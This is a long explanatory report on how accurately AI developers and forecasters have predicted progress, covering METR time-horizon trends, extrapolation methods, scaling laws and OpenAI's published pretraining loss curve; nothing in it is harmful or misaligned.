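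On this path, research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. AI would fully automate research engineering by December and AI research as a whole by February 2027. Greenblatt gave the claim only about a 6% chance. He based his own expectations mainly on extending trends, and he expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 on this path.

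| | Path to powerful AI by March 2027 | Greenblatt's expectation for December 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of research engineers | 1.8 times by March 2026, almost 3 by June, 5 by September | About 1.75 times | Disputed: Anthropic's staff poll gave about 4 in March, Greenblatt later guessed 1.55 for staff in general |
| Engineering tasks that AI usually completes inside the company | One day by March, two weeks by June, many months by September | Nearly one day | Some research tasks of a few days at OpenAI in September |
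| METR's 50% time horizon | About 16 hours by March, 160 by June | 16 hours | At least 16 hours in spring |
| METR's 80% time horizon | No figure | 3 hours | 3 hours in April |
| Automation of research engineering | Complete by December | Incomplete | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model development in August |

Greenblatt guessed that a model's horizon on real tasks inside an AI company was about half its horizon on METR's tests. The path's figures for METR's horizon use this rough conversion, so an eight-hour working day inside the company corresponds to 16 hours on the tests, and two 40-hour weeks correspond to 160 hours.

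Greenblatt's trend-based predictions were too slow. METR measured a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since February. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) dates the three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability to April. Both came about eight months before Greenblatt expected them. He also expected AI companies' annual revenue to reach around $100 billion by May 2027, but the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed that level by July 2026.

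In March 2026, progress toward powerful AI looked surprisingly good, at least on the length of tasks, and Anthropic seemed to be on course. Staying on course meant going from one-day tasks to two-week tasks by June. That is a tenfold increase in three months, which requires a doubling in less than a month. The fastest recent trend that METR has reported is a doubling every 3.6 months.

The June milestone almost certainly failed, and the best evidence is Anthropic's own account. The path required AI to succeed at more than half of two-week tasks by then. But in *When AI builds itself*, published that month, Anthropic wrote that tasks that take several days could come within reach during 2026 and that tasks that take weeks could follow in 2027. The September milestone was even further from being met. The path called for AI that usually completed engineering tasks that take many months, while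 OpenAI was announcing a system whose harder tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The December milestone also looks out of reach. According to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude was doing 26% of the work of developing its new models, up from roughly nothing in February. That is a steep rise in half a year, but still far from full automation. Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) that in early November the company was describing a drastic acceleration from AI as "imminent". On Greenblatt's path, that acceleration would have been well under way by then.

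The speed-up of engineers is much harder to score. Anthropic's poll would mean the company beat the June milestone in March, while Greenblatt's later guess would mean it hadn't reached the March one. The milestones also concern only research engineers, whereas Greenblatt's guess covers other kinds of work as well. Because people don't agree on how to measure the speed-up, the milestones have been nearly useless for testing the claim.

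The larger claim could still come true. On Greenblatt's path, powerful AI arrives about three and a half months after AI fully automates engineering. At that pace, AI would have to fully automate engineering by mid-March 2027 to meet the July 2027 limit.

Early milestones are weak tests of a claim that depends on acceleration, because progress that will accelerate sharply looks much like an ordinary fast trend at first. Passing the March milestone should have raised confidence in Anthropic's date a little, and missing the June one should have lowered it considerably more.

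### OpenAI's goals and other dated claims

OpenAI met its September 2026 goal of an AI research intern on time, by its own metrics. This is evidence that OpenAI plans well, but weaker evidence that it forecasts well, because a company that defines "intern" itself can adjust the definition to fit the system it has built. Its March 2028 goal of a true automated AI researcher is still pending, and Greenblatt thought that most of his arguments against Anthropic's date also applied to it.

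OpenAI has also been too cautious. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts with verdicts on those already due, quotes the company as expecting AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. OpenAI's forecast was about two years too late, an error that went against its commercial interest.

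Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has done much worse. He said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor judged this mostly false, noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to score. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, it hasn't arrived. As recently as June, Anthropic reported large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue. About a year after his first prediction, Musk had moved the date back by about a year, and he stated the new one more confidently.

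Sam Altman's best-known recent claim is that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Nobody can score this prediction fairly unless he first defines AGI, a term he considers overloaded.

Even one speaker's predictions can be hard to date. According to Nolan, Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months away from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which means between July 2026 and January 2027. A few weeks later he told Patel that AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in one or two years, or between February 2027 and February 2028. These windows don't overlap. It is fairer to hold him to the later one, because he hedged the first statement with "may" and the second was closer to a forecast.

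### Six months become six to 18

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of AI progress. Most had underestimated AI. Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd thought they had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd thought someone who expected leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have "done pretty well".

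The cases above fit this reasonably well. Amodei's 90% prediction was due within six months and took 14 to 18 months to come true for merged code. OpenAI's intern took the 11 months the company had allowed, if one accepts the company's metrics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Todd credits him with foreseeing the progress in mathematics as early as July 2025, about 14 months before OpenAI published its solution to the Millennium problem. Musk's 2024 claim is the clear exception, already almost a year past its deadline.

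Todd's rule could mean multiplying developers' waiting times by up to three, or adding up to a year to their dates. These give the same answer for a six-month promise but different answers for longer ones. OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated researcher was 29 months away when the company announced it. Adding up to a year would put its arrival between March 2028 and March 2029, while multiplying the wait by up to three would extend the range to January 2033.

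A fixed delay makes sense if a company has the right plan but runs into the usual hold-ups. If it has overestimated the rate of progress, the delay should grow the further ahead it predicts, because that error builds up every month. Almost all the evidence so far comes from promises of a year or less, which is too short to distinguish the two patterns, so anyone who applies the rule to 2028 should probably allow for both.

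The rule also comes from a period that favored optimistic predictions. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older rate. The faster rate lasted, but if progress had slowed, the same leaders would have made the same promises and fulfilled them much later.

### How memorable misses distort a scorecard

Taylor's collection contains verdicts on 12 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false to some degree, nine of them because they overestimated AI. The collection may overstate how often people in AI exaggerate, because Taylor warns of a selection effect in which people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to be those who expect AI to be impressive soon. Only two of the 12 predictions, Musk's and Amodei's, came from heads of AI companies. The correct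 one came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, who predicted that AI would fail most of a set of hard tasks.

Selective reporting and recall can make even a well-calibrated forecaster look unreliable. Suppose a chief executive makes ten safe predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, and ten bold ones, each with a 30% chance, and states those chances correctly. On average, eight of the safe predictions and three of the bold ones come true, or 11 out of 20. Journalists mostly report the bold ones and leave out the percentages. Readers who later recall all seven bold misses but only one of the three bold hits will remember the chief executive as wrong seven times out of eight.

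Taylor's list of predictions for 2026 includes one by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks half the time by about March. This kind of success is easy to forget because few people write about a prediction that came true a few months early, especially when it only extended a well-known trend.

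Some of the distortion comes from who gets quoted. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, co-founders Amodei and Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI by the company's official date, though many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Anyone who judges Anthropic's forecasts by Amodei's remarks is therefore judging one of its most bullish people.

A scorecard compiled early also contains only the forecasts with the shortest timelines, because the others aren't due yet. And if it marks each prediction true or false at its deadline, one that comes true months late gets the same score as one that is decades off. In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false. OpenAI published a solution to one about nine months after the deadline. The median answer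 in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers had been around 2054. If the scorecard had recorded how late each prediction came true, McLau's would have looked like one of the best of its time.

Companies are selective too, but they favor predictions that appear to have come true. OpenAI announced that it had built its intern, and Amodei brought up the 90% prediction himself once he could argue that it had come true. A reader who learned about predictions only from the people who made them would think they were much more accurate than they were.

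The best protection is to write claims down when people make them, with the exact verb, the deadline and the test, before anyone knows which will be memorable. One of Taylor's readers suggested using software to collect and score every passing prediction by about a hundred prominent people in AI. Greenblatt wanted companies to make more predictions about the next three to 12 months, on things that matter more than lines of code, and promised to praise the executives who did. Anthropic has since made at least one such prediction, writing in June 2026 that it expected Claude's code to be strictly better than its engineers' own "within the year". Someone should ask the company now whether that means by December 2026 or by June 2027, and who will compare the code.

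## How does trend extrapolation work, and when does it fail?

Trend extrapolation needs only published measurements, so anyone can use it to check a developer's timeline claim. But it isn't always more accurate than the developer's claim. Greenblatt's trend-based expectations for 2026 were too slow by almost as much as Amodei's prediction about merged code was too fast.

### From measurements to a forecast

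A forecaster first needs a measure that can keep rising for years. METR's 50% time horizon can, because people do tasks of every length, while a percentage score stops at 100.

The next step is to keep only the models that were the best at release. Developers also release small, cheap models, which would pull the line down even though they reveal little about the best AI available. METR fit its original trend to 17 of the 33 models it had measured. Under this rule, a disappointing flagship that fails to beat the record is left out of the fit, so the fitted doubling time doesn't change. The weak release affects the trend only later, through a longer wait for the next record, so a forecaster should also watch how long the current record has stood.

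The forecaster then takes the base-2 logarithm of each horizon and fits a straight line against the release dates. One unit on that scale is one doubling, so if the line climbs a quarter of a unit per month, the doubling time is four months. The doubling formula then gives the projection,

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

where $H_0$ is the starting horizon, $t$ is the number of months since then and $d$ is the doubling time in months.

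A good projection also includes an interval, because a range of slopes could fit a dozen or so scattered points. METR estimates this range by drawing many random samples from its tasks, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and redoing the calculation for each sample. On its original tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days.

### Fifteen months after GPT-5

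OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its horizon on METR's original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 2.28 hours. METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026, 15.4 months later. A doubling every seven months, the long-run rate, gives

$$2.28 \times 2^{15.4/7} \approx 10.5 \text{ hours},$$

and a doubling every four months gives about 33 hours. The 165-day doubling time gives 16 hours, and its interval runs from 11 to 29.

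In the update, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The seven-month trend's prediction was therefore too low by a factor of about 2.6, and the four-month trend's was only slightly too high, though this comparison is imperfect.

Because a horizon is a property of a model, $t$ should run to the model's release, not to the day METR published the result. Going from 2.28 hours to 27 takes about 3.6 doublings. That is a doubling every 4.3 months if the best model came out on the day of the update, or every 3.6 months if it came out at the start of September, 13 months after GPT-5.

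A bigger problem is that the 27-hour estimate comes from new, harder tasks. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon had already risen to 214 minutes when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. Starting from 214 minutes, the seven-month trend gives 16 hours and the four-month trend gives 51, so the 27-hour estimate is now about halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. METR's own doubling time of about 3.6 months should be a better guide to the pace than either calculation, because it is fitted to more than two models.

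### A long slow trend or a short fast one

METR's January 2026 update shows how much the doubling time depends on where the line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

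A long trend is less sensitive to measurement error than a short one. Suppose a horizon doubles 12 times in six years, and the last measurement is wrong by a factor of two. The true number of doublings is then 11 or 13, and the doubling time changes from six months to about 6.5 or 5.5 months. If the trend covers only one year and three doublings, the same error changes the doubling time from four months to six or three.

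The short trend is still better if the pace has really changed, and there is good evidence that it changed in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers much more than software, also sped up that year, from about eight points a year to about 15 by Epoch AI's estimate. A plausible cause is that developers began to use much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

Some of the speed-up in time horizons could be an artefact of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used the data to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer, instead of assuming that every doubling in length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much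 easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so its successors could reach 30 minutes with relatively little improvement.

That can't be the whole explanation, because progress should then have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, and it didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours a year later, so the horizon doubled a little more often than every four months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either.

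Forecasters were slow to accept the faster trend. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated doubling times of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress had become perhaps 50% faster. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was a compromise between the slow and fast trends. In March, after the release of Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative".

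That second judgement may have been an overreaction. The record had risen from about five hours to 12 in two and a half months, a doubling every two months. Extending that trend to November would have given a forecast of more than 300 hours. METR reported 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original median, though her median may still have been too low given the harder tasks.

For forecasts of a year or less, the trend since 2024 deserves most of the weight because it has lasted more than two years. It is a weaker guide to later years because reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it used little of a developer's computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power. This was a good reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's latest doubling time shows no clear sign of one yet.

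### Growth faster than exponential

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 2,000 hours, a working year, requires a little over six doublings. They would take 19 months, compared with 25 months if the doubling time stayed at four months. The difference matters more in longer forecasts, because the shrinking doubling times add up to only 40 months even for an endless series of doublings, so the formula gives an infinite horizon at that point.

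An infinite horizon, which would mean that AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, is more plausible than it sounds. Someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one without learning much more, so later doublings of the horizon may be easier than earlier ones. AI could also speed up its own development, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found signs of this inside one company.

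The measurements don't clearly support this kind of growth. METR compared three curves on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. However, most of the fast progress came after that comparison. The shortening doubling times in the table above could come from a single change of pace in 2024 or from a pace that keeps rising. If the pace had kept rising, the latest doubling time should be shorter than 89 days, but it is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is only weak evidence for a single change, because the tasks also changed.

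### What makes forecasts too slow

Trend extrapolation most often fails because test scores can hide progress. When a model is much too weak for a test, even a large gain in ability barely moves its score. Under the S-shaped formula behind Epoch AI's index, a model whose ability rises by equal steps might score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and then 50%. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the first three scores would predict about 16% for the fourth model instead of 27%. The next three steps would give 73%, 88% and 95%, so the gains shrink even though ability is still rising at the same rate. A flagship model can therefore seem disappointing because reviewers chose tests that were too hard or too easy for it.

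Time horizons have a similar problem at the low end. Going from two minutes to four is one doubling, and so is going from eight hours to 16, but the first adds only two minutes while the second adds a whole working day. Few people outside the field would notice the first, so steady growth can seem sudden.

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and METR's suite did much the same. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it reported Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. A forecaster who treated that minimum as an exact value would have fitted too slow a trend.

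Some strong models are missing from METR's data. METR doesn't promise to test every release, and each evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. If an untested model has the longest time horizon, the trend line won't reach that level until METR tests a later model that does.

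### What makes forecasts too fast

METR's method can also overestimate the best models when a test is almost too easy for them. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) explained that its test suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so METR had to estimate the length of the others. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too long, and they strongly affect the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction lowered those horizons by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

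The fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, which moves the point where it crosses 50% further out. METR also found that Opus 4.6's horizon was only 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspected that the model was simply good at a few optimisation problems among them.

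These errors have a limited effect on the doubling time. If the newest model's true horizon is 30% below the measured one and the older measurements are right, the error is about half a doubling, or nearly two months of progress at the recent pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias this analysis did not test. They would finish faster than typical workers, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are.

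A larger overestimate comes from using clean tasks to predict messy work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers to most of them. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Reinforcement learning probably widens this gap, because it works best where a program can check the answer. The November update added open-ended tasks, including designing new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

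Two days before that update, OpenAI published some data on its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026). AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If the hours are what a person would need, the agents' 50% horizon was roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

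Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much bigger gap at 80% reliability. The horizons predicted from models' benchmark scores were 33 times those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The 80% figures should be read with caution because some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible as described. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, no agent can have an 80% horizon. This objection, which Naam also discusses, matters less at 50%, where the gap is smaller but still large.

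The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether it is growing. If real-work horizons stay at a ninth of METR's, they double just as often but lag by a little over three doublings, or about 11 months at the recent pace. METR's work on other kinds of tasks supports a constant ratio, since it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to settle the question, but if Naam is right, METR's doubling time is too optimistic for ordinary research work.

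A trend can also end. The fitted line contains no information about chips, money or scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it). METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings. This is reasonable, but once growth slows, forecasts will overestimate progress until several new models have made the slowdown visible.

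### What can push a forecast either way

The trend depends on the tasks used to measure it, even for the same models. In January 2026, an enlarged task suite raised GPT-5's time horizon but lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Those drops helped make the doubling time since 2023 about 20% shorter.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined METR's change of test suite as part of an audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. Across the seven systems that METR had tested on both suites, each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who takes old models' horizons from the old suite and new models' horizons from the new one will count some of this difference as progress. A harder suite could instead understate progress if it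 gives new models shorter horizons than the old suite would have.

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from 62 selected systems, but found that there wasn't enough public data to do it as planned. Only seven systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. The estimate was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR horizon. These gaps make it hard to check from public data whether computing power, better methods or something else produced the trend.

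The audit also found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to fewer than two equally important sources. The 73% probably overstates the problem, because METR's 26 systems each have a 50% and an 80% horizon, which would account for all 52 results. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Costa also chose the systems for this analysis and doesn't present them as a census. Still, if METR's tasks suit AI unusually well, measuring more models on the same tasks won't reveal it.

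The benchmark score developed by Ho and colleagues offers a partial check. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), in the paper's original units, before Epoch AI rescaled them for its index. The paper converts this into a doubling time for time horizons of about five months in its main text and about four in a footnote, where the calculation is. Over three years, a five-month doubling time means growth of about 150-fold and a four-month one about 500-fold. The score comes from dozens of benchmarks, so it is good evidence that progress has been steady and fast. It can't confirm the time horizons in hours, because the conversion to hours uses METR's data.

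Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon wouldn't give a date for automation, because nobody agrees on how long a horizon automation requires. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

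The forecast depends heavily on the choice of threshold. The table shows how long it would take to reach three possible thresholds, starting from METR's 27 hours.

| 50% horizon that counts as automation | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |
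| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 67 months |

Two forecasters who agree on the recent trend could therefore disagree by two years about when it leads to automation. They would disagree by another 11 months if only one of them allowed for the ninefold gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's research work. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but this would move these dates by only about four months on the faster trend.

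Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such thresholds, as signals to reconsider a plan. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. On the faster trend, METR's 50% horizon would reach two working weeks less than six months after the November update.

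## How accurate have scaling forecasts and expert predictions been?

METR published its first time horizons in 2025, so nobody has yet tested how well they forecast over long periods. Scaling laws date from 2020, and developers have relied on them to plan very expensive training runs. The laws have predicted models' loss remarkably well, but they have been a much weaker guide to what a model can do. People who forecast abilities directly, in tournaments and surveys, mostly underestimated progress.

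### What scaling laws promised

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average of this number over a large body of text is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 40% has a loss of about 0.92, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of about 0.69. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

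In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For computing power $C$ the rule was roughly

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. That is a modest return, but a predictable one. A developer could train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before paying for it.

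The 2020 paper also gave advice on how to spend a larger budget, and this didn't last. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the data. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and concluded that the two should grow equally, by a little over three times each. One of their methods was to fit the formula

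$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because text is never fully predictable.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same amount of computing, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, a difference of only 3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%, a gap that nobody could have calculated from the formula.

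The best-known successful scaling forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a sample of the company's own code almost exactly, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of short programming problems, with fairly good accuracy, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But extrapolation would have failed on one test, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing steadily worse on this test, yet GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

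A scaling law doesn't give a date either, because it doesn't predict how much compute developers will buy, how much their methods will improve, or what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Anyone using a loss curve to make a forecast for 2027 has to guess all three.

### GPT-4.5 and the talk of a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other outlets soon published similar stories about Google and Anthropic, and commentators said that scaling had hit a wall. Sam Altman replied on X that "there is no wall".

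OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. The name implied a big step. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes a participant in a discussion of the model who said OpenAI treated each whole version number as a hundredfold increase in scale, which makes half a number a tenfold increase. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, noted that the model cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from the year before. It also cost five times as much as o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had trained to work through a problem before answering.

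OpenAI kept expectations for GPT-4.5 low. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* called the model a research preview, and *On GPT-4.5*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes Altman's warning that it "won't crush benchmarks". Many users were disappointed anyway, as The Algorithmic Bridge's headline *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* suggests.

In late 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses OpenAI had published with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers.

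| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction than the other three models. Its loss was 0.876, against roughly 0.903 for the others, which means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40.5% to 41.6%. It also scored ten points higher on the index than GPT-4o, which came out nine months earlier. That is close to the pace of about 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured for the industry since 2024, so GPT-4.5 was a respectable successor to GPT-4o. But it compared poorly with o1, which had come out earlier and gained more than 15 points with no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes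 much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

The disappointing release showed that, for the moment, larger pretraining runs improved models less for the money than reinforcement learning did. It didn't show that AI was slowing down, and OpenAI's release of o3 seven weeks later was evidence against that conclusion.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which happens afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks a low loss only guarantees a minimum level of ability and doesn't limit the maximum. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

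### Seven times faster

OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026. Pachocki wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. That is a reason to take the figures seriously, since few companies would help their rivals just to impress the public. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt loss as a common measure for safety standards.

METR's analysis covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because only a few models came out after the break. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår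 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Ordinary scaling would have produced the opposite pattern. If developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, the part of the loss that scaling can remove shrinks by the same proportion every year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. For example, if that part starts at 0.40 and falls by a tenth a year, the loss drops by 0.040 in the first year and 0.036 in the second. So either OpenAI's spending on pretraining jumped, or its methods improved much faster than before, or both. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish these explanations.

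One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane one. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied all those improvements at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model of that period as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is true, but treats it as the baseline against which others should be judged.

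The data give this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are about level. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only regained what OpenAI had already reached with GPT-4.5. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That is what one would expect if the wall of 2024 was largely OpenAI's own problem, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain some of Anthropic's speed-up.

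The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test data are limited, and it has changed how its models split text into tokens, which can affect the loss. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop. The next year should help distinguish a backlog from faster research, because a backlog runs out. If OpenAI's loss is still falling by more than 0.1 a year in late 2027, gw's backlog explanation will be much harder to defend.

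The measures of ability show no matching break. Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR sped up in early 2026, according to a METR research note of 5 December reported by Techkoll. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays flat. Extending the loss trend would have produced bad forecasts twice. In 2025 it would have predicted near stagnation at OpenAI, when ability was rising quickly, and in 2026 a sevenfold acceleration that the indices don't show.

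### *Situational Awareness*

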